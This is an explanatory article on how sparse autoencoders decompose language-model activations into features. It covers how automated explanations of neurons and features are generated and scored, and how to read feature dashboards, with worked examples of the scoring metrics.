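# Feature dashboards and automatically generated explanations for sparse autoencoder features

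## Sparse autoencoder features and why they need labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal activity of a language model as a sum of a few components from a very large set. Researchers call the components features and the set a dictionary. Many features track something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script, DNA sequences or errors in computer code, but training gives each one only an index number. To find out what a feature represents, someone has to look at the text that activates it and its effect on the model's output. A feature dashboard is a page that gathers this evidence for one feature. Dictionaries now contain millions of features, far more than people can inspect by hand, so researchers also have a second language model write short descriptions from such evidence, called automatically generated explanations or labels.

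### From neurons to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer computes a long list of numbers called an activation vector. The model turns the last layer's vector into a score for each possible next token. In some parts of the network, each number in the vector is the output of one neuron, so the obvious way to interpret a model is to study what each neuron responds to.

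Individual neurons are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, examined a tiny language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, meaning its own mixture of neurons. The directions interfere with one another, but only slightly as long as few of the concepts come up at once.

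A neuron can come to respond to several unrelated contexts even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with one on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts that context's token with certainty but splits its probability evenly among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the lower loss, and therefore the neuron that responds to both contexts. After several failed attempts to build models whose neurons each respond to one feature, the group instead decomposed the activations of a trained model.

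### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two layers. The encoder takes an activation vector **x** and computes one number for each feature *i*:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

The weights **w**ᵢ and the offset bᵢ come from training, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from those numbers:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

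Here **c** is a constant vector and each **d**ᵢ is a vector of the same length as **x**. Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following loss small on average over a great many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The first term is the squared distance between the real vector and the rebuilt one. The second penalizes activity, which pushes most of the fᵢ to exactly zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This version of the loss comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The factor ‖**d**ᵢ‖, the length of the decoder vector, prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking fᵢ and stretching **d**ᵢ to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. Bricken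 and colleagues had prevented this by holding every **d**ᵢ at length one.

A feature's direction is **d**ᵢ scaled to length one, and its activation on a token is fᵢ times ‖**d**ᵢ‖. The feature contributes its direction to the model's activity on that token, in the amount given by its activation.

Bricken and colleagues focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features for 512 neurons. The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and in each, fewer than 300 fired on an average token. The reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's activations, so up to 35 percent is not captured by the features or by any labels for them.

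Later SAEs keep this structure but set features to zero differently. The penalty on activity also shrinks activations that should be large, so *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) dropped it and kept only the k largest values on each token (a TopK SAE). A JumpReLU SAE zeroes every value below a threshold that is learned separately for each feature. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses JumpReLU for Google's Gemma 3 models, with up to a million features per SAE, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does the same for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The choice affects labelling mainly through weak activations. Gao and colleagues found that a randomly chosen activation of a TopK feature is more likely to fit the feature's main theme, because TopK removes many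 of the small, stray activations.

### Feature density and dead features

Feature density is the fraction of tokens on which a feature's activation is above zero. When Bricken and colleagues plotted the feature densities in their dictionaries, many of the plots had two peaks. In one plot, the peaks were near one token in 100,000 and one in 10 million. They reported informally that almost every feature in the denser group made sense and almost none in the sparser group did. They suspect the sparser group is an artefact of SAE training.

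A dead feature is one that fires on no token of a large sample. Of the 4,096 features in the main dictionary, 168 never fired on 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. Templeton and colleagues, who counted a feature as dead if it did not fire over 10 million tokens, found that the dead share grew with dictionary size, from about 2 percent in the 1-million dictionary to 35 percent in the 4-million one and 65 percent in the 34-million one, which left roughly 12 million features alive in the largest. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90 percent of features die when they took no countermeasures. By initializing the encoder differently and adding a loss term that trains dead features, they reduced this to 7 percent in a dictionary of 16 million. In November 2026, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reported that 92 to 97 percent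 of features were live in SAEs for four small models.

These percentages depend on the text as well as on the SAE. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran 131,000-feature SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens of web text, split into passages of 256 tokens. On average, 15 percent of the features in a layer never fired. The share fell to 5 percent with passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training. It was 1 percent on a collection closer to the SAEs' training text, even with 256-token passages. A feature that looks dead, and so gets no label, may still fire on a kind of text that the sample lacks.

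### Why meaning has to be inferred

Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features. Any set of directions that achieves this meets the objective, whether or not the directions correspond to words, topics or concepts. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore treat a feature as "a candidate unit of analysis rather than a guaranteed semantic concept". McDougall and colleagues go further and call the learned units "latents", to distinguish them from whatever concepts the model uses.

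We can look for a feature's meaning in the text on which it fires and in how the model's output changes when it does. The change in output is more informative in one respect. SAE training uses only activations, not what the rest of the model does with them, so a feature could in principle reflect a regularity in the text that the model doesn't use. Training therefore doesn't require a feature's effect on the output to match the contexts in which it fires, so a match is further evidence of the feature's meaning.

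Feature 3,450 in the dictionary of Bricken and colleagues is a good example, though they picked it because it was easy to check. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which this feature fires. The latter share is 25 percent where the feature is barely active and 98 percent at activations above 5. When the feature is on, it raises the scores of tokens that make up Arabic characters. When the researchers switched it off, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. The label "Arabic script" fits both the tokens that activate the feature and its effect on the model's predictions, but it describes strong activations much better than weak ones.

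### Specificity and sensitivity

The label's specificity and sensitivity need to be assessed separately. *Specificity*, as these papers use the word, is how reliably the concept is present when the feature fires, while *sensitivity* is how reliably the feature fires when the concept is present. The Arabic feature does well on specificity but less well on sensitivity, because it does not fire on the common prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature fires.

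Statisticians use "sensitivity" in the same way, but they call the first quantity precision. They use "specificity" for the share of cases *without* the concept in which the detector does not fire. For sparse features, the difference between the two measures is large. The Arabic feature has a precision of 81 percent, but the same figures imply a specificity, in the statisticians' sense, above 99.9 percent. Nearly every rare feature would score high on specificity in this sense, whatever its label, because it is almost always inactive.

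Sensitivity is harder to measure, since it requires text that contains the concept but was chosen without looking at the feature. Templeton and colleagues said they had no rigorous, scalable way to do it, and used spot checks instead. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured it without using labels. They showed a language model 15 snippets on which a feature fires, had it write 10 similar ones, and counted how many of those made the feature fire. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on at most half of the new snippets. Human judges who compared failed snippets with the originals rated 79 percent of them indistinguishable, so the failures were mostly due to the features rather than the generated text. However, the sample leaves out rare features and those that need long contexts, which made up about four fifths of the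 features drawn from this million-feature dictionary.

Huang and colleagues reworded existing texts and checked whether the feature still fired. In SAEs for the small model GPT-2, rare features' average score on this test fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as the number of features allowed on each token rose from 32 to 128, even though the reconstructions improved. Some rare features may track exact wording, in which case they should stop firing when the text is reworded. Still, better reconstruction does not guarantee features that are easier to label accurately.

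### Putting a number on a label

Suppose a feature fires only where a text names a chess opening, but its label is just "chess". A scorer, a language model that sees the label but not the activations, reads ten snippets and guesses how strongly the feature fires on each, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Snippet | True activation | Scorer's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Names a chess opening | 10 | 9 |
| Names a chess opening | 6 | 7 |
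| Mentions a chess club | 0 | 8 |
| Mentions a chess set | 0 | 6 |
| Six snippets without chess | 0 each | 0 each |

If a guess above 5 counts as "fires", the chess label gets eight of the ten snippets right, an accuracy of 0.8. A worthless label that led the scorer to answer "silent" every time would also get 0.8. *Balanced accuracy* separates the two by averaging the success rate on firing snippets (2 of 2 for the chess label) with the success rate on silent ones (6 of 8). The chess label gets 0.875 and the worthless one gets 0.5.

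*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses the graded guesses and needs no cut-off. It is the chance that a random firing snippet gets a higher guess than a random silent one, with ties counting half. The scorer ranks 15 of the example's 16 firing-silent pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.94. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average. *Correlation* measures how closely the guesses follow the true activations in a linear relationship. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relationship, and is 0.68 in the example. If a scorer gives every snippet the same guess, the correlation is undefined, and Bricken and colleagues recorded it as zero.

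One label on one set of snippets has now received scores of 0.68, 0.8, 0.875 and 0.94. Even scores with the same name can differ in this way. The detection score measures whether a scorer can pick out the snippets that activate a feature. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses plain accuracy for this score, while *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses AUROC.

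The example also shows how easily the terms can be confused. The feature fires only on snippets about chess, so its specificity for chess is perfect, but it fires on only two of the four chess snippets, so its sensitivity is one half. If we instead use the *label* to predict when the feature fires, the label has perfect recall (the machine-learning word for sensitivity) and a precision of one half. Gao and colleagues warn about this pattern, in which an explanation is too broad but still looks convincing. The ten snippets also understate the problem. In ordinary text, mentions of chess without an opening could easily outnumber the openings, and the label would wrongly predict that the feature fires on every such mention.

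### From activations to a score

To label features, researchers first run the language model and its SAE over a large body of text and record where each feature fires. They then collect example snippets for each feature. These snippets and an estimate of the feature's effect on the next token make up most of the dashboard. A language model, the explainer, reads some of the snippets and writes an explanation. The scorer then uses the explanation to predict where the feature fires in a different set of snippets, and the score measures how well these predictions match the record.

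Anyone who relies on an automatically generated explanation has to ask whether it fits the feature and whether its score shows that it does. A poor score may mean a poor explanation, but Tian and colleagues point out that it may equally come from a feature that fails to fire where it should. A good score may come from text snippets that were too easy to tell apart. Van der Ben and colleagues distinguish a score's validity, or whether it captures interpretability at all, from its reliability, or whether it stays stable when someone changes the text sample or the explainer. They argue that no one can claim a score is valid unless it is reliable.

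## Explaining single neurons, 2021 to 2023

Researchers explained and scored individual neurons before they applied the same procedure to SAE features. The procedure grew out of a manual method in which researchers ran a large collection of text through a model, sorted the text by how strongly one neuron responded, and read the top examples. If those examples had something in common, the neuron presumably detected it. Researchers had been studying image networks this way since at least 2014.

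### One neuron, several apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried the method on BERT, a language model from Google. They treated each of the 768 numbers in the vector that BERT's final layer computes for a whole sentence as a neuron. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 were questions about what a song means, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. In 58,645 passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences for the same neuron began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in September 1940. In a sample of online novels, the top sentences described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who had searched only one of these collections would have found a clear meaning for the neuron and had no reason to doubt it.

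Neuron 221 was not unusual. Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Two people judged each set, and both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets from neurons, compared with 14 percent of the sets of random sentences. Across four text collections, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Both annotators also found a pattern in 82 percent of the top-activating sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of the 768 neurons. A random direction is unlikely to have a special role in BERT, so a pattern in a direction's ten top-activating sentences is weak evidence that the model uses that direction.

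Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, each collection covers a narrow range of language, so its top examples come from a different region of BERT's vector space. A simple classifier could identify which collection a sentence came from using the vectors alone. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Third, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One of the six annotators found 1.6 patterns per direction and another found 0.56.

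Some directions did have a stable meaning. The group divided each collection into five bands by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from band to band. By chance, 1.7 percent of neuron-word pairs should show such a trend in a single collection. The group found that 23 to 30 percent did, but only 1.9 percent showed a trend in all four collections. That is still far above chance for four collections, but most trends found in one collection did not hold in all of them.

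The group advised testing every interpretation on several datasets. Their main experiments covered only one model's sentence vectors, with an informal look at two earlier layers. But text collections are narrow, which is a problem for anyone who interprets any kind of unit from its top examples.

### Explain, simulate, score

Reading by hand also takes too long. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in all. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to write an explanation for each neuron and then test its own explanations.

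The first step was to record each neuron's activations on a large sample of text, which *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes as 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens from the model's training data. For each neuron, GPT-4 received five excerpts with the highest activations on any single token. The prompt listed every token with its activation, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10, and included worked examples for other neurons. GPT-4 then wrote a short phrase describing what the neuron responds to.

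GPT-4 then acted as the scorer, which OpenAI calls the simulator. For each token in new excerpts, it assigned a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10, and the predicted activation was the probability-weighted average of those numbers. For example, if GPT-4 assigned a probability of 0.5 to 8 and 0.5 to 10, the prediction was 9.

The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted activations *s* and the true ones *a*, taken over all tokens *t* in the scoring excerpts together:

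$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

A bar marks the average over those tokens. Doubling all the predictions leaves the score unchanged, so the scorer only has to get the relative sizes right.

Half of the ten scoring excerpts were top-activating and half were random. Random text alone would be the better test if there were enough of it, but ten excerpts contain only 640 tokens. A random sample this small will probably contain no strong activation unless the feature is very common, as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which later used the procedure on SAE features. Adding top-activating excerpts solves this problem but makes the test easier, because the strong activations are concentrated in half of the text. Both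 research groups got much lower scores when they used only random excerpts.

### A worked example

Suppose a neuron fires on "stop" only when the word follows "never", but the explainer describes it as firing on "the word 'stop'". For simplicity, assume the scoring text is one top excerpt and one random excerpt, each four tokens long.

| Excerpt | Token | True activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|---|
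| Top | We | 0 | 0 |
| Top | never | 2 | 0 |
| Top | stop | 10 | 9 |
| Top | singing | 0 | 1 |
| Random | The | 0 | 0 |
| Random | soup | 0 | 0 |
| Random | was | 0 | 0 |
| Random | cold | 0 | 0 |

The true activations average 1.5 and the predictions average 1.25. The numerator is 75 and the denominator is √86 × √69.5, or about 77.3, so the score is 0.97. The explanation is too broad, but these eight tokens don't show that.

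If we replace the random excerpt with "The bus stop closed", the neuron stays inactive, but the scorer again predicts 9 for "stop". The score falls to 0.61, even though the neuron and the explanation are the same. A random excerpt will rarely contain the word that exposes the mistake, so we should expect the higher score.

Bills and colleagues found a "don't stop" neuron and noticed that the explanations were too broad. EleutherAI, a research group that later developed scores that need less compute, uses the same case to show that simulation favours broad explanations.

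### Checking the score against the model's output

Correlation with the activations says nothing about what a neuron does to the model's predictions. Bills and colleagues therefore had a more demanding score, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes on the paper, describe as the gold standard. It replaces the neuron's true activations with the simulated ones, runs the rest of the model, and measures how far the predictions for the next token move:

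$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{simulated}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}$$

Here *D* is the average Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of difference between probability distributions, computed between the model's normal predictions and its predictions after the replacement. In the denominator, the neuron's activation on every token is replaced with its mean. A score of 1 means that substituting the simulated activations leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 means that it changes them as much as substituting the mean does, on average.

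This score takes much more compute. Bills and colleagues found that correlation tracked it reasonably well, so they mostly used correlation. They also checked that people preferred the higher-scoring explanations, because GPT-4 could in principle have written explanations that helped it predict activations but made no sense to people.

### Most neurons scored poorly

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 explanations scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly. It described most of the high-scoring ones as "not very interesting". Scores were lower in later layers, averaging only 0.147 in layer 10. They also dropped steeply for neurons from larger models, which is a problem because the method is meant for the largest models.

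Lee and colleagues found little sign that a clumsy prompt caused GPT-4's low scores. They compared OpenAI's list of tokens and numbers with four simpler formats, such as plain text followed by a list of the strongly activating tokens. When a weaker model, GPT-3.5, wrote the explanations, this plain-text format raised the average score for random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. When GPT-4 wrote them, all five formats averaged about 0.12, though the plain-text format used less than half as many tokens as OpenAI's.

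Their study also shows that an explanation can look good next to a neuron's activations but predict them badly. Five of the researchers rated GPT-4's explanations from 1 to 5 while looking at each neuron's activations, and the average was about 4.4. The neurons came from those that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data, but such neurons averaged only about 0.23 in Lee and colleagues' own simulations. Part of that gap must come from selecting neurons for a high score, and part may come from using GPT-3.5 as the scorer.

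OpenAI reported that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people. Cunningham and colleagues describe the same comparison more favourably, calling GPT-4's explanations "very close to the average quality" of human explanations. If human explanations were only slightly better, a better writer would not help much, so much of the difficulty must lie in the neurons or in the demand for a short description.

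Revising the explanations raised their scores. GPT-4 proposed texts that might contradict its explanation, the researchers measured the neuron's activations on them, and GPT-4 rewrote the explanation based on the results. In the worked example, a sentence about a bus stop would be such a text. Top-activating examples cannot provide this evidence because the neuron fires in all of them. Scores also rose when the researchers used stronger explainers and when they trained models with different activation functions, which turn a neuron's input into its output.

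OpenAI released the explanations, scores and activations for all 307,200 neurons so that others could check them. In August 2023, it disclosed in the accompanying code repository, *Automated interpretability* (2023), that it had mistakenly run GPT-2 with a slightly different activation function from the original. For the smaller model GPT-2 Small, the recorded activations were off by 0.009 at the median and 0.17 at the 99.9th percentile, and the model behaved almost the same with either function.

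### Does the neuron fire on what the explanation describes?

OpenAI took a score of 0.8 to mean that an explanation accounts for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the stronger claim that a neuron fires on all the text its explanation describes and on nothing else. They found that about 1,700 of the released explanations (0.6 percent) scored at least 0.8, and drew 300 of these at random.

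For each of the 300, they built two sets of sentences. To find cases where the neuron should fire but doesn't, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence around each. To find cases where the neuron fires but shouldn't, they searched a large corpus for text that activates it and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the text fits the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95 percent of them valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

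The neuron fired on 64 percent of the text that fit its explanation (the precision), and the explanation covered 50 percent of the text on which the neuron fired (the recall). The F1 score, their harmonic mean, was 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons scored 0.00, so GPT-4's explanations did contain information about their neurons. Among these 300, however, a higher simulation score did not go with a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1). The sample included only simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, so it could not show how well the score separates good explanations from bad ones over its whole range.

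The test counts any activation above zero as firing, but GPT-4 had seen only the neuron's strongest examples. The low recall may therefore come partly from weak activations that OpenAI never claimed to explain. The low precision can't be explained this way, because counting weak activations tends to raise precision, and the neuron still did not fire on 36 percent of the text that fit its explanation.

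GPT-4 explained one neuron as "days of the week", but the neuron fired on "Wednesday" in "every Wednesday evening" and not on "Thursday" at the start of a sentence. The days it missed did not follow the word "on", and it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on". GPT-4 had apparently picked out what was most obvious in the examples and missed the grammatical context. Another neuron, supposedly for small or minor changes, fired about as strongly when the researchers replaced the adjectives with their opposites, such as "major" and "enormous". The researchers found at least six cases of this kind among 100 explanations that didn't cover some of the text their neurons fired on. In most of the other errors, the neuron fired on something coherent but unrelated to the explanation, as expected of a polysemantic neuron.

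Huang and colleagues use a small calculation to show how such explanations can still get high simulation scores. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". On a test with equal numbers of both years, its precision is 0.5. The simulation score will reveal the mistake only if "2001" turns up in the scoring text. If a fraction *p* of excerpts contain it, the chance that at least one of five random excerpts does is

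$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001, that chance is about half a percent, so the explanation would get a perfect score almost every time. Generating text from the explanation, as Huang and colleagues did, exposes this kind of error directly.

### Does changing the neuron change the model's behaviour?

A neuron might fire on every mention of a year even if the model doesn't use it to process years. Huang and colleagues tested for this by swapping activations between two runs of the model. Given "The year after 2023 is", GPT-2 XL should continue with 2024. The researchers also run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and copy the neuron's activation from that run into the run on the 2023 prompt. If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron does not determine the year in this task.

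They designed two tasks for each of several common concepts, including numbers, verbs, locations and names of people. One task required the capital of a country, for example, and another required a verb in the past tense. GPT-2 XL had to solve every unmodified example, so a failure after the swap could not be due to the task being too hard for it. Each task had 256 pairs of inputs, and the score was the share of pairs in which the swap produced the expected answer.

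Since a single neuron might have too little influence to detect, they also swapped whole groups. They ranked the neurons by how confidently GPT-4 had explained them as representing the concept, took a top percentage, and compared them with a random group of the same size. On most tasks, the two groups had about the same effect. Neurons with explanations about numbers did better than random ones, but far worse than a third group, which the researchers had chosen because its neurons fired on the relevant tokens in the test inputs and not on others. They found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way.

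This third group had an advantage, because the researchers chose it using the test inputs. Even so, it shows that some groups of that size did affect the answers and that GPT-4's explanations failed to find them, so the size of the groups was not the only problem. In the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons whose activations best matched the concept accounted for 80 percent of the effect. On most of these tasks, choosing which neurons to edit at random would have worked about as well as using the explanations.

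A neuron that fails on a handful of tasks could still have a causal role in one that nobody tried. OpenAI had not claimed such a role, and it acknowledged that its explanations covered only the text that activates a neuron, not the effects further on. It noted that a neuron that fires on full stops could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or adding one to a count of sentences.

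### Objections to neurons and objections to explanations

Some of these failures come from choosing neurons as the unit to explain. A short phrase cannot accurately describe a polysemantic neuron. Huang and colleagues also found that concepts were spread over many neurons. They trained a simple classifier to recognise a concept from the activations of 16 neurons that GPT-4 had linked to it in similar explanations. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.73, only slightly higher than the 0.69 it reached with 16 random neurons from the same layer.

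Bills and colleagues had their own evidence that neurons were a poor choice of unit to explain. They started from random directions in layer 10, had GPT-4 explain each one, adjusted the direction so that its activations better matched the simulated ones, and repeated the process. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison favors the directions because the procedure optimized their score, but it shows that a layer can contain directions much easier to describe than its neurons.

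SAEs find directions without using explanations or scores, which makes the comparison fairer. Cunningham and colleagues applied the OpenAI procedure to SAE features in Pythia-70M, a small language model, and found that these features scored well above the model's individual dimensions and random directions in the early layers. The advantage shrank with depth and almost vanished in the last layer. Paulo and colleagues later also found SAE features much more interpretable than neurons. Work on neurons has continued with *NeuronScope* (2026), which uses several cooperating language-model agents to sort a neuron's activations into separate meanings and refine an explanation for each. This gives higher correlations than a single explanation.

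SAE features may be better units than neurons, but the other objections still apply to them. A feature's top examples can differ between text collections, as neuron 221's did. Its strongest activations may also be a poor guide to the rest. In image models, Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the highest activations accounted for only a very small part of a neuron's causal effect, and that the inputs behind weaker activations were often very different. The calculation about the years 2000 and 2001 also applies to features, as does the distinction between firing on a concept and affecting behaviour that depends on it. Scoring methods other than simulation have problems too. Oikarinen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found that many common measures of explanation quality did not change even after massive changes to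 the labels marking where a concept is present.

Ambiguous wording is also a problem, whatever unit is being explained. Huang and colleagues ask whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks, and whether "pizza and related food items" means Italian food, pizza ingredients or both. More than 30 percent of the explanations in OpenAI's dataset contain the phrase "related to". Different readers, including different scoring models, can make different predictions from such a phrase. Huang and colleagues would prefer explanations in a formal language, such as a programming language, where the meaning is fixed. These would be easier to test, but people would need training to read them, and plain English was attractive mainly because it is easy to read.

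## The feature dashboard and how to read it

The examples that activate a feature most strongly can mislead a reader, just as they can for a neuron. The dashboards that Bricken and colleagues put online in October 2023 therefore include text from the feature's whole range of activations and estimates of the feature's effect on the model's output. The group published a page for every feature in 90 dictionaries, and developers of the main open-source tools later copied the layout. A companion view lists all the features that are active on each token of 25 passages.

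### Example texts

To find examples, the group ran the model on 100 million tokens of its training text, taking only ten tokens from each passage, and recorded where each feature fired. The dashboard lists the tokens with the highest activations, each with the four tokens on either side. Tokens on which the feature is active have an orange background. These examples are the quickest way to form a first guess about the feature.

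Sometimes the evidence for what a feature responds to is there but hard to see. Three features in the main dictionary fire on base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. One of them prefers letters and another prefers digits, but feature 1,544 followed no obvious rule. The top examples for all three looked like gibberish before they were decoded. The clue was a token that stands for six spaces in a row. When the researchers decoded the examples, only those for feature 1,544 contained readable text.

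The dashboard also has examples of weaker activations. The group divided the range between zero and the feature's highest activation into 11 equal intervals and drew random examples from each. If a feature has a second meaning, it is likely to appear in these examples. Bricken and colleagues had noticed that many neurons seem to have a single meaning at their highest activations but have several at lower ones.

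### The activation histogram and density

The intervals get equal space on the page, but weak activations are usually much more common than strong ones. The activation histogram corrects for this by showing how many tokens fall at each activation level, excluding those where the feature is inactive.

Suppose a feature has a highest activation of 6 and we divide its range into three intervals.

| Activation | Share of the tokens on which the feature fires | Share of those tokens that fit the label |
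|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | 5% | 100% |
| 2 to 4 | 15% | 90% |
| 0 to 2 | 80% | 25% |

The top examples all fit the label. If the page shows the same number of examples from each interval, about 72 percent of them fit. But the label fits only 38.5 percent of the tokens on which the feature fires. Weighting each token by its activation, using the midpoint of each interval, raises the figure to 57 percent. Someone who wants to use the feature as a detector, treating any activation as a sign of the concept, needs the unweighted figure. The weighted figure is more relevant for understanding what most of the feature's contribution to the model's activity is about. Bricken and colleagues recommend a plot weighted this way for judging how much the weak activations matter.

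The shape of the histogram can also be informative. One feature fires on abbreviations for the PLOS scientific journals in citations. Its histogram has two peaks, and the feature has a single clear meaning only in the larger peak. Someone who sees two peaks should read examples from both before writing a label.

Feature density, which usually appears beside the histogram, is a quick check on a label. A feature that fires on 2 percent of all tokens can't be specific to chess openings, whatever its top examples look like, because chess openings are much rarer than that. A low density is harder to interpret, because the feature could represent a rare concept or only a small part of a common one. Both the density and the histogram are computed from one sample of text and can change with a different sample.

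### The Arabic-script feature

Feature 3,450, the Arabic-script feature, shows how much the histogram can add. The group coloured its histogram by how much more likely each token is in Arabic script than in the training text as a whole.

The colours show the Arabic share falling from 98 percent at strong activations to 25 percent at the weakest, with 81 percent overall. Anyone who read only the top examples would label the feature "Arabic script" and see almost nothing to contradict it. Those examples would look the same if the overall share were 20 percent, so we can't use them to judge how far to trust the label at lower activations.

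Arabic is so rare in the training text that its 25 percent share of the weak activations is still about 190 times what chance would give. But a token on which the feature barely fires is three times as likely to be non-Arabic as Arabic. Most of the feature's total activation comes from Arabic text, so the label describes its main contribution well.

Feature 3,450 misses the Arabic prefix "al-", which feature 3,134 covers, but it misses other Arabic tokens too. The model's tokenizer often splits an Arabic character into two tokens, and feature 3,450 typically fires only on the last one, while feature 3,399 fires on the first. This is hard to discover from the page for feature 3,450, where the missed tokens have no coloured background. The companion view shows every active feature on a passage, so we can see which features fire on those tokens.

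Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the Arabic score was 0.74. The correlation reflects both false alarms and misses, but it depends on the quality of the score as well as on the feature. Similar comparisons gave 0.8 for a feature that fires on DNA sequences, 0.55 for one that fires on Hebrew and 0.38 for one of the base64 features. The researchers think the base64 figure is low mostly because their test also accepted hexadecimal strings, for which the dictionary has a separate feature. A test like this would be hard to write for most features, such as one about fantasy games, so readers have to rely on the examples.

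### Logit weights

The dashboard also lists the tokens that the feature makes more likely and less likely to come next. A logit is the score that the model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. For the one-layer model, the logit weights of feature *i* are

$$\mathbf{v}_i = \mathbf{d}_i \, W_{\text{down}} \, \pi \, L \, W_{\text{unembed}}$$

Here **d**ᵢ is the feature's direction, a row of 512 numbers, one for each neuron. The matrix W_down converts neuron activations into the vector that the layer passes on. The model then normalizes this vector. To approximate that step, π subtracts the mean and L rescales the entries. W_unembed produces one weight for each token in the vocabulary. Adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the group shifted the weights to make their median zero.

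If the feature has activation *f*, it adds roughly *f* times the logit weight to each token's score. For two tokens A and B, this multiplies the odds of A against B by

$$e^{f\,(v_A - v_B)}$$

If the weights differ by 0.5, an activation of 1 multiplies the odds by about 1.6 and an activation of 8 multiplies them by about 55. A mistake about strong activations is therefore much more serious in this model than one about weak activations. Bricken and colleagues expect large activations to matter more in deeper models too, but say they have no conclusive argument for this.

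For the Arabic feature, the histogram of logit weights has a large peak at zero and a small one far to the right. The small peak consists of Arabic characters and tokens that help make them up. We can also use logit weights to correct a label that describes the examples too literally. One feature from a smaller dictionary fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical text, but also on "special" and "this". It promotes tokens such as "denominator" and "latter", so a better label is that it predicts the rest of a noun phrase.

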